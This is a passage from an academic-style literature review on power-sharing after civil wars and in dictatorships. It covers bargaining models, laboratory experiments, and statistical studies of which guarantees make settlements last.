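Courts, constitutions and parliaments can impose such penalties on a ruler. In *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) give the example of England after 1688, when the Crown could no longer finance the government without Parliament's cooperation. They argue that where institutions are weak, a ruler can easily close the legislature or replace the judges, so a promise to share power through them is least credible in the countries that most need it. After the regime change of 2019, Sudan's army promised elections within 39 months, but no institution was strong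 enough to hold it to that promise.

### Power-sharing that enforces itself

If neither institutions nor outsiders can reliably enforce a settlement, the weaker side must depend on its own capacity to fight. Roessler and Ohls study this case in *Self-Enforcing Power Sharing in Weak States* (2018), using evidence mainly from sub-Saharan Africa. They argue that stable power sharing emerges only when the ruling group and its rival could each credibly threaten to retake the state if the other shut it out. Groups can best make that threat when they are large and live near the capital. The rival's strength makes the ruler share power, while the ruling group's strength deters the rival from using its share to take over the government.

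Sharing power exposes a ruler to the risk of a coup. A rival inside the government has access to soldiers, weapons and the capital, while an excluded rebel leader has to build a force from nothing. A ruler who admits a strong rival accepts this danger to avoid a civil war. Suppose that excluding the rival would give the ruler a 40 percent chance of losing everything in a rebellion. He would keep 60 percent of the prize on average, before subtracting the damage from the war. If he instead gave the rival a third of the prize and ran a 10 percent risk of a coup, he would also keep about 60 percent on average, so he should share to avoid the damage. But if an excluded rival had only a 10 percent chance of overthrowing him, exclusion would leave him with 90 percent on average, and he would have no reason to offer anything.

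Roessler calls this choice the coup-civil war trap. Similarly, in the formal model in *Power-Sharing Coalitions and Ethnic Armed Conflict*, the risk of rebellion falls when rulers satisfy the violent factions of other groups by sharing power, but the risk of coups remains. Neither arrangement gives weak groups much protection. A small group far from the capital cannot threaten to retake it, and its share depends on someone else's goodwill or on an outside guarantor.

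The Kurds of northern Iraq illustrate both effects of letting a group keep its arms. Meng and colleagues note that the Kurdish militia, the Peshmerga, gave Baghdad more to lose by breaking its autonomy deals. When wars with the United States weakened the central government in 1991 and 2003, the Kurds' existing army and administration also helped them become independent in practice, though not formally.

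### Why dictators share power

Dictators face a similar problem with their generals, ministers and rival factions. The political scientist Milan Svolik assumes that a dictatorship has no independent authority to enforce agreements among powerful people, and that violence is always available as a last resort. Meng and colleagues build on this and distinguish sharing spoils from sharing power, much as Hartzell and Mehler do for peace settlements. Saudi citizens, for example, get public-sector jobs in return for not organising politically, but the jobs give them no way to hold the ruler to the bargain. Power-sharing requires a change that would leave the ruler worse off if he broke his word. Many cabinet posts in peace settlements probably do not do this.

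A minister of defence has some means of protecting his share of power, because he controls appointments and troops and can threaten a coup if the ruler tries to remove him or cut that share. Meng and colleagues conclude that a calculating ruler will share power only if a rival can punish him for refusing, the rival will not use its new position to overthrow him, and he is willing to accept less power and income. The last condition can fail even when sharing would keep him safe. In one model, a ruler who weakens his rivals as much as possible expects an eventual revolt, but he prefers many years of undivided income to a secure reign with less income. Even when the ruler is willing to share power, his officers may resist, since merging armies means serving beside men who killed their comrades.

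Paine (2024), in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, studies the second condition. Giving the opposition more power makes the ruler's promises more credible, but the opposition cannot credibly promise not to use that power to take the rest. A ruler may therefore refuse to share power even if refusing brings a revolt.

Researchers disagree about which effect usually dominates. Roessler assumes that African rulers can commit to very little, so bringing rivals into the government leads to conflict. Anne Meng assumes that some concessions, such as giving a rival control of the defence ministry, do constrain a ruler, and she expects stability. Past relations between the groups may determine which effect dominates. In earlier work, Paine argued that promises were least credible in countries with large precolonial states, where wars and slave raiding had left lasting distrust.

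Deals hold better among people who have fought on the same side. In *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* (2022), Meng and Paine examined African regimes from 1960 to 2017 and found that those founded by victorious rebels seldom collapsed and suffered fewer coups than other authoritarian regimes. They argue that a rebel leader in a long and intense fight has to delegate control to his commanders to win battles. By the time they take power, each has years of evidence about how the others behave when they could betray him. Rebel regimes also appoint a separate minister of defence more often.

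This finding is encouraging for allies but of limited use to former enemies, whose shared history is one of fighting each other. The cases may also overrepresent trust, since movements whose commanders betrayed one another would have been less likely to win and so to be included. Still, the finding suggests that trust can grow if two sides depend on each other for some time while both are still armed.

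### Laboratory experiments

Civil wars offer no clean test of these models because nobody can measure how much a rebel leader cares about the future, but experimenters can set this value themselves. Herbst and colleagues, in the experiment on unequal bargainers, studied how strength affects the division. In *Bargaining in the shadow of a commitment problem*, Reed, Clark and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned players to conditions that create such a problem. Dustin Tingley varied how much the future matters when a shift in power is coming.

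In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley paired students anonymously over a computer. One player proposed a division of a prize worth 1, and the other accepted or rejected it. After a rejection, the computer drew a winner, who took the prize in every remaining period, and both players paid 0.2. The responding player's chance of winning the draw was 0.7 in the first period and 0.3 in every later period, and both players knew this. After each period, the game continued with a probability of 0.3 for half of the students and 0.7 for the others.

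With these numbers, the inequality has *p* = 0.7, *q* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.2, and *d* is the chance of another period. When *d* is 0.7, rejection is worth 2.13 to the responding player and the best possible peace is worth 1.56, so the player should reject every first offer. When *d* is 0.3, rejection is worth only 0.80, and the player should accept any offer of at least 0.73.

Each condition had 36 students, in sessions of twelve. Every student played against each of the others in the room, then repeated the sequence. Tingley paid them a dollar for every point they earned in one of the two rounds, chosen at random.

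| First offers rejected in the second round | Future matters more (*d* = 0.7) | Future matters less (*d* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| All offers | 63% | 51% |
| Offers of at least 0.5 | 61% | 45% |
| Offers of at least 0.7 | 61% | 35% |

The gap for all offers could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08), but the gap for generous offers is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* below 0.01). In the first round, the two conditions had almost the same rejection rate over all offers, so the students seem to have learned the logic by playing.

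The effect goes in the direction the theory predicts, but the rejection rates do not match its predictions. Perfectly calculating players would have rejected every first offer when *d* was 0.7, but the students accepted more than a third of them. When *d* was 0.3, the students rejected about a third of the generous offers, most of which they should have taken. Proposers also contributed to the breakdowns, since their average offer in this condition was 0.63, below the 0.73 that the theory requires. A shift in power therefore seems to explain why some bargains fail more often than others, but people also reject bargains that would have held.

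Tingley suspected that more experienced players would come closer to the theory. He ran the game with a class of undergraduates, some before and some after a lecture on repeated games. Those who had heard the lecture were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a first offer, but the margin of error ran from −5 to 25, so this is weak evidence for his suspicion.

McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, reached a similar result with a different model. In their model, open conflict leaves the two sides in very different positions than a settlement would, so the winner of a fight gains a lasting advantage. Their subjects also chose risky conflict more often as the future became more important. Both results differ from the usual finding for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both lose if both cheat.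 In that game, players usually cooperate more when they expect to meet again.

The students risked a few dollars and did not face the danger of annihilation that is central to Walter's theory. They also had no remedies to choose from. Tingley proposed later experiments on whether talk alone would help or whether players need costlier mechanisms, and he cited a model by Chadefaux in which the problem disappears once the two sides can bargain over the distribution of power. In Tingley's experiment, power shifted from 0.7 to 0.3 whatever the players agreed.

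## Statistical studies of who is given a share

Tingley could tell his students exactly how likely each of them was to win. Researchers testing whether shares follow strength in real civil wars have to estimate that probability from things they can observe, and they have to decide what counts as a share. Much of their disagreement comes from these two choices.

### Rebel strength and the terms of settlements

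If a side's share depends on its war value, a government should be more willing to share power with strong rebels than with weak ones. Early statistical studies did not find this. Gent (2011), in *Relative Rebel Strength and Power Sharing in Intrastate Conflicts*, traced the failure to their measures of strength, which did not compare the rebels with the government they were fighting. Ten thousand rebels threaten a state with 15,000 soldiers far more than a state with 400,000. Using a relative measure, Gent found that power-sharing became more likely as rebels grew stronger, and that the link was stronger for political power-sharing than for territorial or military power-sharing. *Power parity and peace?*, an article on which civil wars end in settlement, similarly criticizes earlier research for often inferring the balance of power from features of the whole country, and uses troop numbers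 instead.

Johnson found no clear evidence that any set of conditions predicts an agreement to share power. The settlements she counted involved 168 pairs of a government and a rebel group in 48 countries. She wanted to know whether power-sharing appears mainly in conflicts that were already easy to settle, so she tested whether each type could be predicted from the country's income, army, terrain and ethnic diversity, the length and deadliness of the war, and the rebels' relative strength. By her account, Walter's *Committing to Peace* and a 2009 study by Mattes and Savun support the same conclusion.

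Gent's criticism cannot explain Johnson's result, because Johnson also measured the rebels' strength relative to the government's. Her choice of cases might explain it. Her data contain only signed settlements, and she deliberately left out ceasefires and agreements from heavily lopsided conflicts. This removes many of the weakest rebels, and if most of the remaining groups were strong enough to win a settlement, differences in their strength may no longer matter much.

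An invented example shows how large this effect could be.

| | Weak rebels | Strong rebels |
|---|---|---|
| Wars that end in a settlement | 10% | 40% |
| Settlements that include power-sharing | 70% | 70% |
| All wars that end in power-sharing | 7% | 28% |

Across all the wars in this example, strong rebels get power-sharing four times as often as weak ones, but a researcher who studied only the settlements would correctly find no difference between strong and weak rebels in those cases.

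Johnson's coding would also hide an effect of rebel strength if strong rebels obtain larger shares rather than different kinds of terms. Her dataset records only whether a settlement contains each type of power-sharing, so one that gives the rebels half the officer corps is coded the same as one that gives them a single post in the high command. Her source for rebel strength sorts groups into a few categories, and because it ends in 2011, some settlements drop out of the test.

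Dankenbring and Ruhe (2026), in *Forecasting Peace Agreement Content*, used finer coding, based on the detailed record of what each agreement covers in the database Bell and colleagues had used, which now contains 1,868 peace agreements. They calculated one score for each pair of enemies in each quarter-year in which the two signed an agreement. The score is high when an agreement includes terms that parties seldom manage to settle, such as political reform, and low when it includes only easy ones, such as a prisoner exchange.

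Dankenbring and Ruhe estimated rebels' strength by how far from the capital the fighting took place, allowing for the size of the country. In wars over control of the central government, most of their models showed compromise peaking at intermediate distances. They expected this because rebels in a remote province cannot force a government to concede much, while rebels on the edge of the capital expect to win everything and have little reason to settle. The pattern weakened or disappeared in their most flexible model.

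They then tested how well they could predict the terms of agreements kept out of the calculation. A simple model based on the type of war and the location of the fighting scored a term the parties had agreed on higher than one they had not in about 75 percent of comparisons. But models without location predicted the terms just as well. Where rebels fight therefore helps predict what they will get, but other facts about the war provide the same information. The score measures the difficulty and detail of the terms, not the size of anybody's share.

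Outside pressure also affects the terms. Sanctions seem to make compromise more likely in wars over the central government and less likely in wars over territory, according to a project summary published by the German research foundation DFG. This fits Howard and Stark's view that outsiders, as well as the balance of force, shaped the settlements of the 1990s.

### Why strength predicts political terms best

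Gent's weaker results for territorial terms may reflect what different rebels want. Buhaug (2006), in *Relative Capability and Rebel Objective in Civil War*, argues that a group's strength relative to the state decides whether it tries to overthrow the government or to secede. Groups try to take the capital when the state is weak or unstable, but they cannot hope to capture a capable state, so they fight for a territory of their own instead. In Buhaug's analysis of conflicts from 1946 to 1999, different conditions predicted the two kinds of war, which supports this account.

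Territorial terms would then often go to groups too weak to threaten the capital. Even if these groups get exactly what their strength allows, a statistical test would show little connection between strength and territorial power-sharing, because the strongest groups were asking for something else.

Researchers often count two arrangements as military power-sharing, but Johnson separates them. One places rebel leaders in the high command, the officer corps or the defence ministry. The other merges rebel fighters into the national army, and Johnson points out that this takes away rebel leaders' most valuable bargaining chip. In her data, 52 percent of settlements provide for merging troops and only 18.5 percent give rebel leaders a place in command. A measure that combines the two counts a sacrifice by the rebels as a government concession, and there is no reason to expect stronger rebels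 to be more likely to make that sacrifice.

### Groups that get no agreement

Few civil wars end in a peace agreement, and the rebel groups that sign one are probably stronger than most. Clayton argues in *Relative rebel strength and the onset and outcome of civil war mediation* that a government is more likely to accept mediation when rebels threaten its survival, because it fears further violence. Clayton adds that strong rebels have the greatest leverage to negotiate ways of enforcing a settlement. Weak rebels would then be at a disadvantage both in getting an agreement and in making it enforceable.

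An estimate of what a weak side can expect may be too high if it is based only on settlements. Suppose researchers found that the typical settlement gave rebels a third of the cabinet. That figure would describe rebels who had survived for years and frightened a government into talks. It would exclude groups that the army crushed in six months and those that broke up or faded away without terms. The bargaining models suggest that many such groups would have received little or nothing.

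### How large the share is

A few researchers have compared the size of each side's share with its strength. Park (2015), in *Power and Civil War Termination Bargaining*, built a dataset of bargaining over political power during civil wars. Park found that the weaker side, whether rebels or government, demanded more political power than its strength would predict, and that the stronger side was willing to concede more than that strength warranted. Park argues that this happens because the weaker side has more to fear after signing, and the stronger side concedes more to ease that fear.

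If a weak side fears broken promises, a promised share of 40 percent with a 75 percent chance of being honoured is worth the same to it as a certain share of 30 percent. A settlement that looks generous on paper may therefore give the weak side no more than its strength would secure, after allowing for the risk of betrayal.

Park (2023), in *Understanding Bargaining Behavior during Civil War*, turned this idea into a model. It extends Rubinstein's bargaining game by letting the stronger side break the agreement after signing it. When neither side expects anyone to enforce the agreement, the stronger side offers more than relative power implies and the weaker side demands more. When both expect foreign peacekeepers to enforce it, their offers stay closer to the balance of power. Park illustrates the model with five rounds of bargaining in Sierra Leone's civil wars between 1991 and 2002, though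 evidence from one country cannot establish a general pattern. The model implies that a reliable guarantor may reduce the share offered to the weaker side, although it makes that share more valuable.

The best evidence on the size of shares comes from ordinary cabinets rather than peace settlements. Francois and colleagues used biographical databases, places of birth and local experts to identify the ethnic group of more than 90 percent of the ministers in their 15 African countries. In the version published in 2015, they present their findings as a challenge to the idea that a narrow ethnic clique monopolises power until a coup installs the next one. Groups with at least a tenth of the population had a minister in 94.5 percent of the years studied, and groups with at least a twentieth had one in 83.7 percent. On an index that rises as cabinets become less proportional, the African countries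 averaged 17, while a comparison group of democracies, where the index compares parties' posts with their votes, averaged 34.

These proportional cabinets are a problem for the claim that force alone determines shares. Francois and colleagues treat a group's size as a measure of the threat it poses, and they report that models without coups and revolutions fit the data less well. But Morelli and colleagues estimated the military power of ethnic groups by other means and found that relative population predicted the winner of a conflict hardly better than guessing. If that is right, cabinet seats depend on something other than the chance of winning a war.

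The threat of a coup may reconcile the two findings. In the model of Francois and colleagues, a larger group has a larger elite, which takes more posts in total to keep loyal. This could hold even if the group would lose a war. The threat of a coup is still a kind of force, but a side has it only while its members are in government and close to power.

The premium for the leader's group moves to another group when the presidency does. When Ahmed Sékou Touré, Guinea's first president and a Malinke, died in 1984, power passed to a Susu leader. The Malinke lost most of their extra posts and the Susu gained some, although neither group's share of the population had suddenly changed. Among the nine or so most powerful posts, the premium averaged about 21 percentage points, or roughly two posts, the leader's own and one more. Whoever controls the government can thus take more than strength or numbers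 would give, much as the player who makes the offer does in the model of Herrera and colleagues.

### The same offer after a stalemate and after a victory

The effect of offering rebels a share of power can also depend on how the war ended. Mukherjee (2006), in *Why Political Power-Sharing Agreements Lead to Enduring Peaceful Resolution*, modelled such offers. In the model, after a stalemate, the government knows its own military capacity better than the rebels do, and it can use the offer to mislead them about this and then defeat them. The offer therefore worsens the commitment problem, civilians give the rebel leaders more support, and the war becomes more likely to resume.

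After a decisive victory by either side, the same offer has the opposite effect. It draws civilian support away from the insurgent leaders and makes fighting harder for them, so they have reason to accept and stay at peace. Mukherjee tested these predictions on 111 civil wars between 1944 and 1999 by estimating how the risk of renewed war changed over time, and the data supported them.

Peace may last longer when a victor shares power partly because the victor has already shown how strong it is, so its offer cannot be a bluff. Selection may also explain part of the result, since victors who choose to share power may be unusually conciliatory and likely to keep the peace anyway. Mukherjee's test measures whether peace lasted, not how much the loser received. A defeated side has little to gain from more fighting, so the bargaining models predict that it will get a small share, even if a reliable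 one. Most peace agreements end long wars that neither side won, the category in which Mukherjee found peace more likely to fail.

### When share and strength diverge

Morelli and colleagues tested whether a mismatch between a group's strength and its political share is associated with conflict. They needed to know how likely each politically relevant ethnic group in Africa and the Middle East was to win a fight against its government between 1992 and 2012, but most of these groups had never fought their government.

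Morelli and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on conflicts that took place and used it to estimate every group's chance of beating its government. Conflict databases seldom record a winner, so they counted the side that lost the smaller fraction of its population as each year's winner. Where another database did record the winner, this rule agreed with it 77 percent of the time. The training data consisted of 657 observations of African and Asian conflicts, each with 198 characteristics, including population, terrain, distance from the capital and foreign support. The model classified 70 percent of outcomes correctly, compared with 64 percent for a prediction based on population alone. The average estimated chance of winning was 28 percent, but the estimate for any one group is rough.

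They measured political power with a ranking that runs from groups that suffer discrimination to groups that rule alone. They called a group mismatched if it was in the top quarter for military power but the lower half for political power, or in the bottom quarter for military power but the upper half for political power.

Groups without a mismatch fought their government in about 11 percent of years. Mismatched groups were about 5 percentage points more likely to fight than other groups in the same country and year. Morelli and colleagues describe this as an increase of about 30 percent in their summary, 30 to 50 percent in their analysis and about 50 percent in their conclusion. An increase from 11 percent to 16 percent is a rise of about 45 percent, so the often-quoted 30 percent is at the low end of their range.

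They measured the gap more precisely in 14 sub-Saharan countries by comparing each group's cabinet seats with those of the ruling group. In the half of cases with smaller gaps, changes in the gap had no detectable connection with conflict. In the other half, the risk of conflict rose steeply as the gap widened. For groups with more military than political power, a gap wider by 0.14 went with a 9-point rise in the chance of conflict, roughly doubling the average. The risk began to rise at a gap of about 0.09. This fits their prediction that a small mismatch does little harm.

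The evidence on overgenerous shares is less clear. When Morelli and colleagues compared different groups in the same country, those with more political than military power were also more likely to be in conflict. When they followed the same group over time, this effect disappeared, and a group became more likely to fight only when its military power had outgrown its political power. These data therefore only partly support the worry that a government will attack a disarmed partner to take back offices.

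Morelli and colleagues call their findings mainly descriptive and do not claim that mismatch causes war. War may instead cause the mismatch, if groups shut out of government go to war and grow stronger by fighting. Groups with little political power may also arm themselves because they already intend to rebel. Or the measure may simply reflect exclusion from power, which other researchers regard as itself a cause of war.

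They offer evidence against each possibility. The gap tended to widen about three years before a group's first conflict, and groups that began a period with a mismatch were more likely to fight later in it. Their estimates of strength also rely mostly on slow-changing characteristics such as geography, which a group cannot alter to prepare for war. But the estimates also use each group's history of war and peace, so they are not fully independent of the conflicts they help to explain.

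To check whether exclusion alone explained the pattern, they examined 30 cases in which a group lost political rank, typically falling from junior partner in government to having no power. In ten cases the group fought the government that year or within the next five years, and the median estimated chance of winning for these groups was 0.55. In the 20 cases without such a conflict, the median was 0.24. The sample is small, but the results fit the shifting-power calculation, in which a side with little chance of winning accepts the loss of its share because war would leave it worse off.

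## Statistical studies of which guarantees last

A weaker side can lose what a settlement gave it if the war starts again, or gradually while the peace holds. Conflict databases record deaths year by year, but records of unpaid pensions and powerless ministers are much less complete. Most statistical studies of guarantees therefore test whether the fighting stopped.

### Outside guarantors and several kinds of power-sharing

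In Walter's data, 55 percent of wars between states ended in a bargain, against fewer than 20 percent of civil wars. She explained the difference by the danger of disarming without protection, and concluded that the parties usually needed an outside guarantor. Researchers have since looked for substitutes. *Mediation Resources Peace Agreements* (2024), a review for mediators, describes substitutes such as power-sharing that lets each side check the other and ways for the parties to signal their commitment.

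The best-known evidence for power-sharing as a substitute comes from Hartzell and Hoddie's *Crafting Peace* (2007) and their 2003 article. They counted how many of the four kinds of power-sharing (political, military, territorial and economic) each settlement contained, and found that peace lasted longer after settlements with more kinds. Having several kinds can protect a group if one fails, since a group that loses its ministers may still have its officers or its region. But 37 of their 38 settlements contained at least one kind, so their data could show little about how settlements with power-sharing compare with those without it.

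Fontana and colleagues repeated the test on PAIC, their dataset of 286 political agreements from 1989 to 2016. Like Hartzell and Hoddie, they estimated how an agreement's terms changed the risk of renewed fighting over the next five years. They counted six kinds of power-sharing, adding the courts, the civil service and commissions. They left out territorial autonomy because it involves no joint decision-making.

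Each additional kind of guarantee was associated with a 17 percent lower risk of renewed fighting, but the margin of error ranged from about 40 percent lower to almost 20 percent higher, so the data do not confirm that more kinds are better. Adding territorial autonomy to the count did not change the overall conclusion.

When Fontana and colleagues tested the six kinds separately, only seats on commissions clearly helped. An example is the ceasefire commission in Burundi's 2000 agreement, where the government, the armed movements and outside organisations were to decide by consensus. Agreements that reserved seats on such bodies for rival groups had about a 72 percent lower risk of renewed fighting, but were only 8 percent more likely to survive than agreements with no power-sharing. Both figures are possible if about nine in ten agreements without such seats survived the five years.

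Fontana and colleagues suggest that commissions help because the parties set them up early and politicians can leave unpopular decisions to them. But a seat on a commission is a modest share of power, and PAIC records only what the parties promised, so the result does not show that the seats gave anyone real influence.

### Johnson's theory of pre-emptive defection

Johnson argues that earlier studies mixed guarantees that expire with guarantees that last. She studies 124 settlements, which include 168 pairs of a government and a rebel group. She counts a pair's conflict as ended if the rebel group disappears from the conflict data within six months of signing and stays inactive for at least five years. By this test, conflict ended for 72 pairs, or 43 percent.

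Walter's model assumes that disarmament harms both sides equally and that each has an even chance of winning the post-war election. Johnson rejects both assumptions, since the government keeps an army and has the advantage in the election. As the transition goes on, the rebels see more clearly that they will lose, and they have fewer troops left to respond with. A rebel leader who expects to lose therefore has a reason to go back to war early, even if the government has kept all its promises. Johnson calls this *pre-emptive defection*. In Angola in 1992, for instance, the parties were carrying out their agreement on schedule when the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi did badly in the first round of the presidential election and returned to war.

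In an invented example, control of the state is worth 100, and a rebel group can expect 30 from fighting today but only 5 once it has disarmed. A settlement gives the group some cabinet posts for two years and has it disarm before an election that it has a 10 percent chance of winning. That chance is worth 10, so the group should leave before disarming unless the posts are worth at least 20. A permanent quota worth 35, which holds whoever wins, makes staying the better choice.

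Johnson tested this by estimating the chance that conflict would end under different settlement terms, holding the country's income, army, terrain and ethnic diversity, and the war's length and deadliness, at average values. The table groups her results by the comparison they come from.

| Comparison | Terms of the settlement | Predicted chance that conflict ends |
|---|---|---|
| Political terms | Neither transitional nor constitutional power-sharing | 58% |
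| | Transitional power-sharing | 22% |
| | Constitutional power-sharing | 94% |
| Military terms | Merging the rank and file only | 29% |
| | Merging the rank and file and sharing command posts | 82% |
| Centre and regions | Lasting share in central government or military command | 53% |
| | Regional autonomy or devolved resources | 67% |
| | Both | 92% |

Transitional power-sharing did worse than no political power-sharing. The theory's explanation is that a temporary coalition sets the date on which the rebels will probably lose their posts. With constitutional terms, the predicted chance fell only from 94 to 91 percent when Johnson assumed a deadlier war and a larger government army. Without power-sharing, the chance fell quickly as the government's army grew.

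The military results fit the same logic. Merging the rank and file had no detectable effect by itself. Settlements did much better when they also gave rebel leaders command posts, which gave them some say over how the merged force was used. Studies that count both measures as military power-sharing may therefore have attributed to the merger an effect that came from the command posts.

The estimates are less reliable than they look. Johnson describes the 58 percent as the chance without power-sharing, but her model for the political comparison leaves out territorial and military terms, so that group includes some settlements that gave rebels autonomy or army posts. In the comparison of centre and regions, her coefficients imply a chance of only about 12 percent for settlements with no lasting share of power in either, a group that includes the transitional coalitions. The 94 percent figure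 is based on only about 22 settlements, the 17.7 percent of the 124 that contained constitutional terms.

Johnson lists 16 African power-sharing settlements from 1990 to 2005. Conflict ended after all eight constitutional settlements and none of the eight transitional ones. This result depends partly on how she classified difficult cases. She counts Angola's 2002 agreement as constitutional, but the rebels signed it weeks after the army killed their leader, Savimbi, and their military defeat probably did more to end the war than the terms did.

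### Raising the cost of returning to war

Power-sharing is meant to make the parties less afraid of each other. Mattes and Savun (2009), in *Fostering Peace After Civil War*, distinguish such *fear-reducing* terms, which also include outside guarantees, from *cost-increasing* terms, which raise the cost of returning to war. Separating the armies is a cost-increasing term because each side would have to move its forces before attacking. In bargaining models of war, a higher cost of fighting widens the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war.

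Mattes and Savun studied civil-war agreements from 1945 to 2005 and found that cost-increasing terms reduced the chance of renewed war. Among the fear-reducing terms, political power-sharing looked the most promising. That seems to conflict with Johnson's finding on transitional coalitions, but she points out that earlier researchers had not separated these coalitions from lasting political terms. The average effect of both types could be positive even if one does harm.

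These guarantees matter most during disarmament, but many agreements include little about it. In *Costly Concessions*, Palik (2025) examined 292 peace agreements signed between 1975 and 2021. Only 78 provided for all three parts of the usual programme, in which fighters hand in their weapons, leave their units and return to civilian life. Of those 78, 55 percent set up a national commission to run the programme and 62 percent gave a role to a third party, so more than a third had no outsider involved at the stage Walter considers most dangerous. Palik compared the content of the agreements and did not test which programmes kept the peace.

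In *Pathways for Overcoming Commitment Problems in the Transition from Intrastate Conflict*, Kumek, Duran and Çiçek (2026) compared 34 comprehensive agreements signed between 1989 and 2007 to find which combinations of conditions led to peace. Half of the agreements led to a lasting end of violence over the following 15 years. They scored each agreement on power-sharing, justice for wartime abuses, reform of the state, international assistance, and how fully the parties carried out the terms. No single condition was present in nearly all the successes. Power-sharing with international assistance was not enough by itself, as in Cambodia after 1991 and Angola after 1994, but it usually worked when the parties also carried out most of the agreement. Power-sharing with broad reforms also usually worked when the parties carried out the reforms.

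By a simpler count of their published scores, 11 of the 23 agreements that provided for more than one kind of power-sharing led to lasting peace, compared with 6 of the other 11. Of the 16 agreements that the parties largely carried out, 11 led to lasting peace, compared with 6 of the other 18. Carrying out an agreement thus seems to matter more than including more than one kind of power-sharing in it. But low implementation can be a result of renewed war as well as a cause, because Kumek and colleagues measured implementation over the ten years after signing, and parties who have gone back to war stop carrying out their agreement.

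### Violence before and after an agreement

Mueller and Rauh (2022), in *Building Bridges to Peace*, instead compared each country with itself in the months before and after an agreement, using 440 power-sharing agreements signed between 1989 and 2020. In the six months after signing, violence was 8 percent less likely to occur in a given month than in the six months before, and 18 percent less intense, measured by deaths. Over 12 and 18 months, the estimated effects were smaller and mostly too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

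The effect may fade quickly because many of these documents are steps in a negotiation. Within ten months, the parties had replaced more than half of them with new agreements. The 73 comprehensive agreements, which tried to settle the whole conflict, did better. In the 12 months after signing, violence was about 10 percent less likely and about 30 percent less intense than in the 12 months before, and the effect did not fade over 18 months. Even so, almost 90 percent of the power-sharing agreements failed to stop the violence completely.

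Mueller and Rauh also used a computer model that forecasts conflict from news reports and past violence. Its forecasts from the year before an agreement did not predict the drop in violence that followed, which suggests that violence was not already about to fall for reasons visible at the time. Among countries whose comprehensive agreements lasted ten years, the share with any violence fell from about 80 percent to about 30 percent. The 30 percent figure makes the agreements look more successful than they were, because those that collapsed early had dropped out of the sample by then.

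Violence can also come from armed groups that never signed a settlement. Ottmann (2020), in *Peace for our time?*, studied battles between such groups and the signatories of 65 settlements in Africa and Asia. He used monthly data on the power-sharing that the parties put into practice, rather than what the agreements promised. *Personalized* power-sharing gives named rebel leaders posts in the national cabinet. *Structural* power-sharing changes the rules through regional autonomy, parliamentary quotas or proportional elections.

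Having more rebel ministers was associated with less fighting against groups outside the settlement. Ottmann's model predicts about 27 deaths a month with no rebels in the cabinet, 19 with two and 10 with six. Structural terms were associated with more fighting, from 13 deaths a month with none in place to 30 with one and 76 with two. Ottmann argues that ministers can use state income to pay their fighters and reward their supporters, which leaves fewer recruits for a new rebellion. Structural terms spread power more widely, he argues, so the signatories have less to hand out and their rivals have more room to organise. The pattern also appeared when he compared different months after the same settlement.

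Ottmann's and Johnson's results concern different dangers. Lasting rules may protect a weaker side against the government it signed with, while cabinet posts help both signatories fight off everyone else. A rebel leader may need both kinds of protection. Of Ottmann's 65 settlements, 32 ended in renewed war between the signatories, usually within a year, so the government was often the more immediate threat.

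### How much outside enforcement adds

Like Walter, other researchers give great weight to outsiders. *How Does International Intervention Work to Secure Peace Settlements After Civil Conflicts?* (Matanock and Lichtenheld 2022) describes an emerging consensus that intervention can secure peace by helping the parties with their commitment problem, although researchers disagree about whether it works mainly through military force or by other means. Virginia Page Fortna found that peace lasts longer where peacekeepers are present.

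Johnson found that, once she had accounted for power-sharing, settlements that invited peacekeepers were no more likely to end a conflict than others. She also found that terms for oversight and arbitration made no clear difference. Kumek and colleagues compared 34 agreements and found that half succeeded, both among those with strong provisions for international assistance (12 of 24) and among the rest (5 of 10).

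The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. Johnson, like Kumek and colleagues, coded what the text of an agreement provided for, whereas Fortna studied peacekeepers on the ground. A provision for peacekeepers does not show how many soldiers came or what they were allowed to do. Johnson also included only signed settlements, not failed negotiations. If guarantors matter mainly because they persuade frightened rebels to sign, her data would miss that effect. She distinguishes ending a conflict from prolonging a peace, and accepts that peacekeepers may prolong peace.

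When Mueller and Rauh accounted for peacekeeping troops and budgets, the estimated effect of power-sharing barely changed, and peacekeeping had no statistically clear effect of its own. Violence fell sharply before the peacekeepers arrived and was lowest a month beforehand, either because the agreement had already calmed the fighting or because the parties were reacting to the news that peacekeepers were coming.

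Fontana and colleagues obtained the most favourable of the newer results. In their most detailed model, peacekeeping operations were associated with a 71 percent lower risk of renewed fighting, but the margin of error included no effect. Outside enforcement probably helps to get an agreement signed and to protect the parties while they disarm. Most missions eventually leave, and there is much less evidence that enforcement protects the weaker side after disarmament.

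### Critics of power-sharing

Some scholars think power-sharing creates later problems even when it stops a war. According to Nesr (2025), Horowitz argues that guaranteed seats and vetoes produce institutional gridlock. The sociologist Rupert Taylor describes such settlements as pacts among elites, a "peace cartel" that pushes ordinary civic politics aside. E-International Relations' *On the Brink* explains how power-sharing can collapse when parties that benefit from the existing rules refuse to change them, deadlock persists, and some begin to think they would do better outside the arrangement.

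In *Sustainable Peace* (2005), Philip Roeder and Donald Rothchild argue that power-sharing may help start a transition but later hinders stable democracy. They prefer to divide power, leaving many matters to private life and giving others to separate institutions with different majorities, so that no single election decides everything. Monica Toft goes further in a 2010 article, making a case for rebel victory because peace after a negotiated settlement is, she argues, less stable.

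Defenders of power-sharing can answer Horowitz with Lijphart's 1977 argument that the real alternative to power-sharing in deeply divided societies is no democracy at all, rather than ordinary majority rule. They can answer Toft with Johnson's results, because an average over all settlements combines temporary coalitions that did badly with lasting terms that did well. Toft's remedy also does not help a side that cannot win.

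The long-run objection is harder to answer because Johnson followed each conflict for only five years, which is too short to test whether vetoes cause trouble a generation later. She notes recent violence in Lebanon, Mali and Mozambique, and suggests that governments might accept permanent ethnic quotas because they benefit from the divisions the quotas preserve. She mentions the idea of a sunset clause, which ends a guarantee after a set period, but by her own theory the weaker side has the most to fear from a guarantee that expires.

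A further type of guarantee, *constraining* power-sharing, may avoid part of the dilemma. It limits what any government may do to the people it rules, for example through independent courts. *Engineering Democracy?*, a preprint of August 2026, compares the three types across 155 countries from 1975 to 2015 and finds that constraining terms had the most consistent positive effect on the quality of democracy. Dispersive terms showed a small benefit and inclusive terms a small harm, but neither differed clearly from zero. The pattern was the same in countries that had recently been at war.

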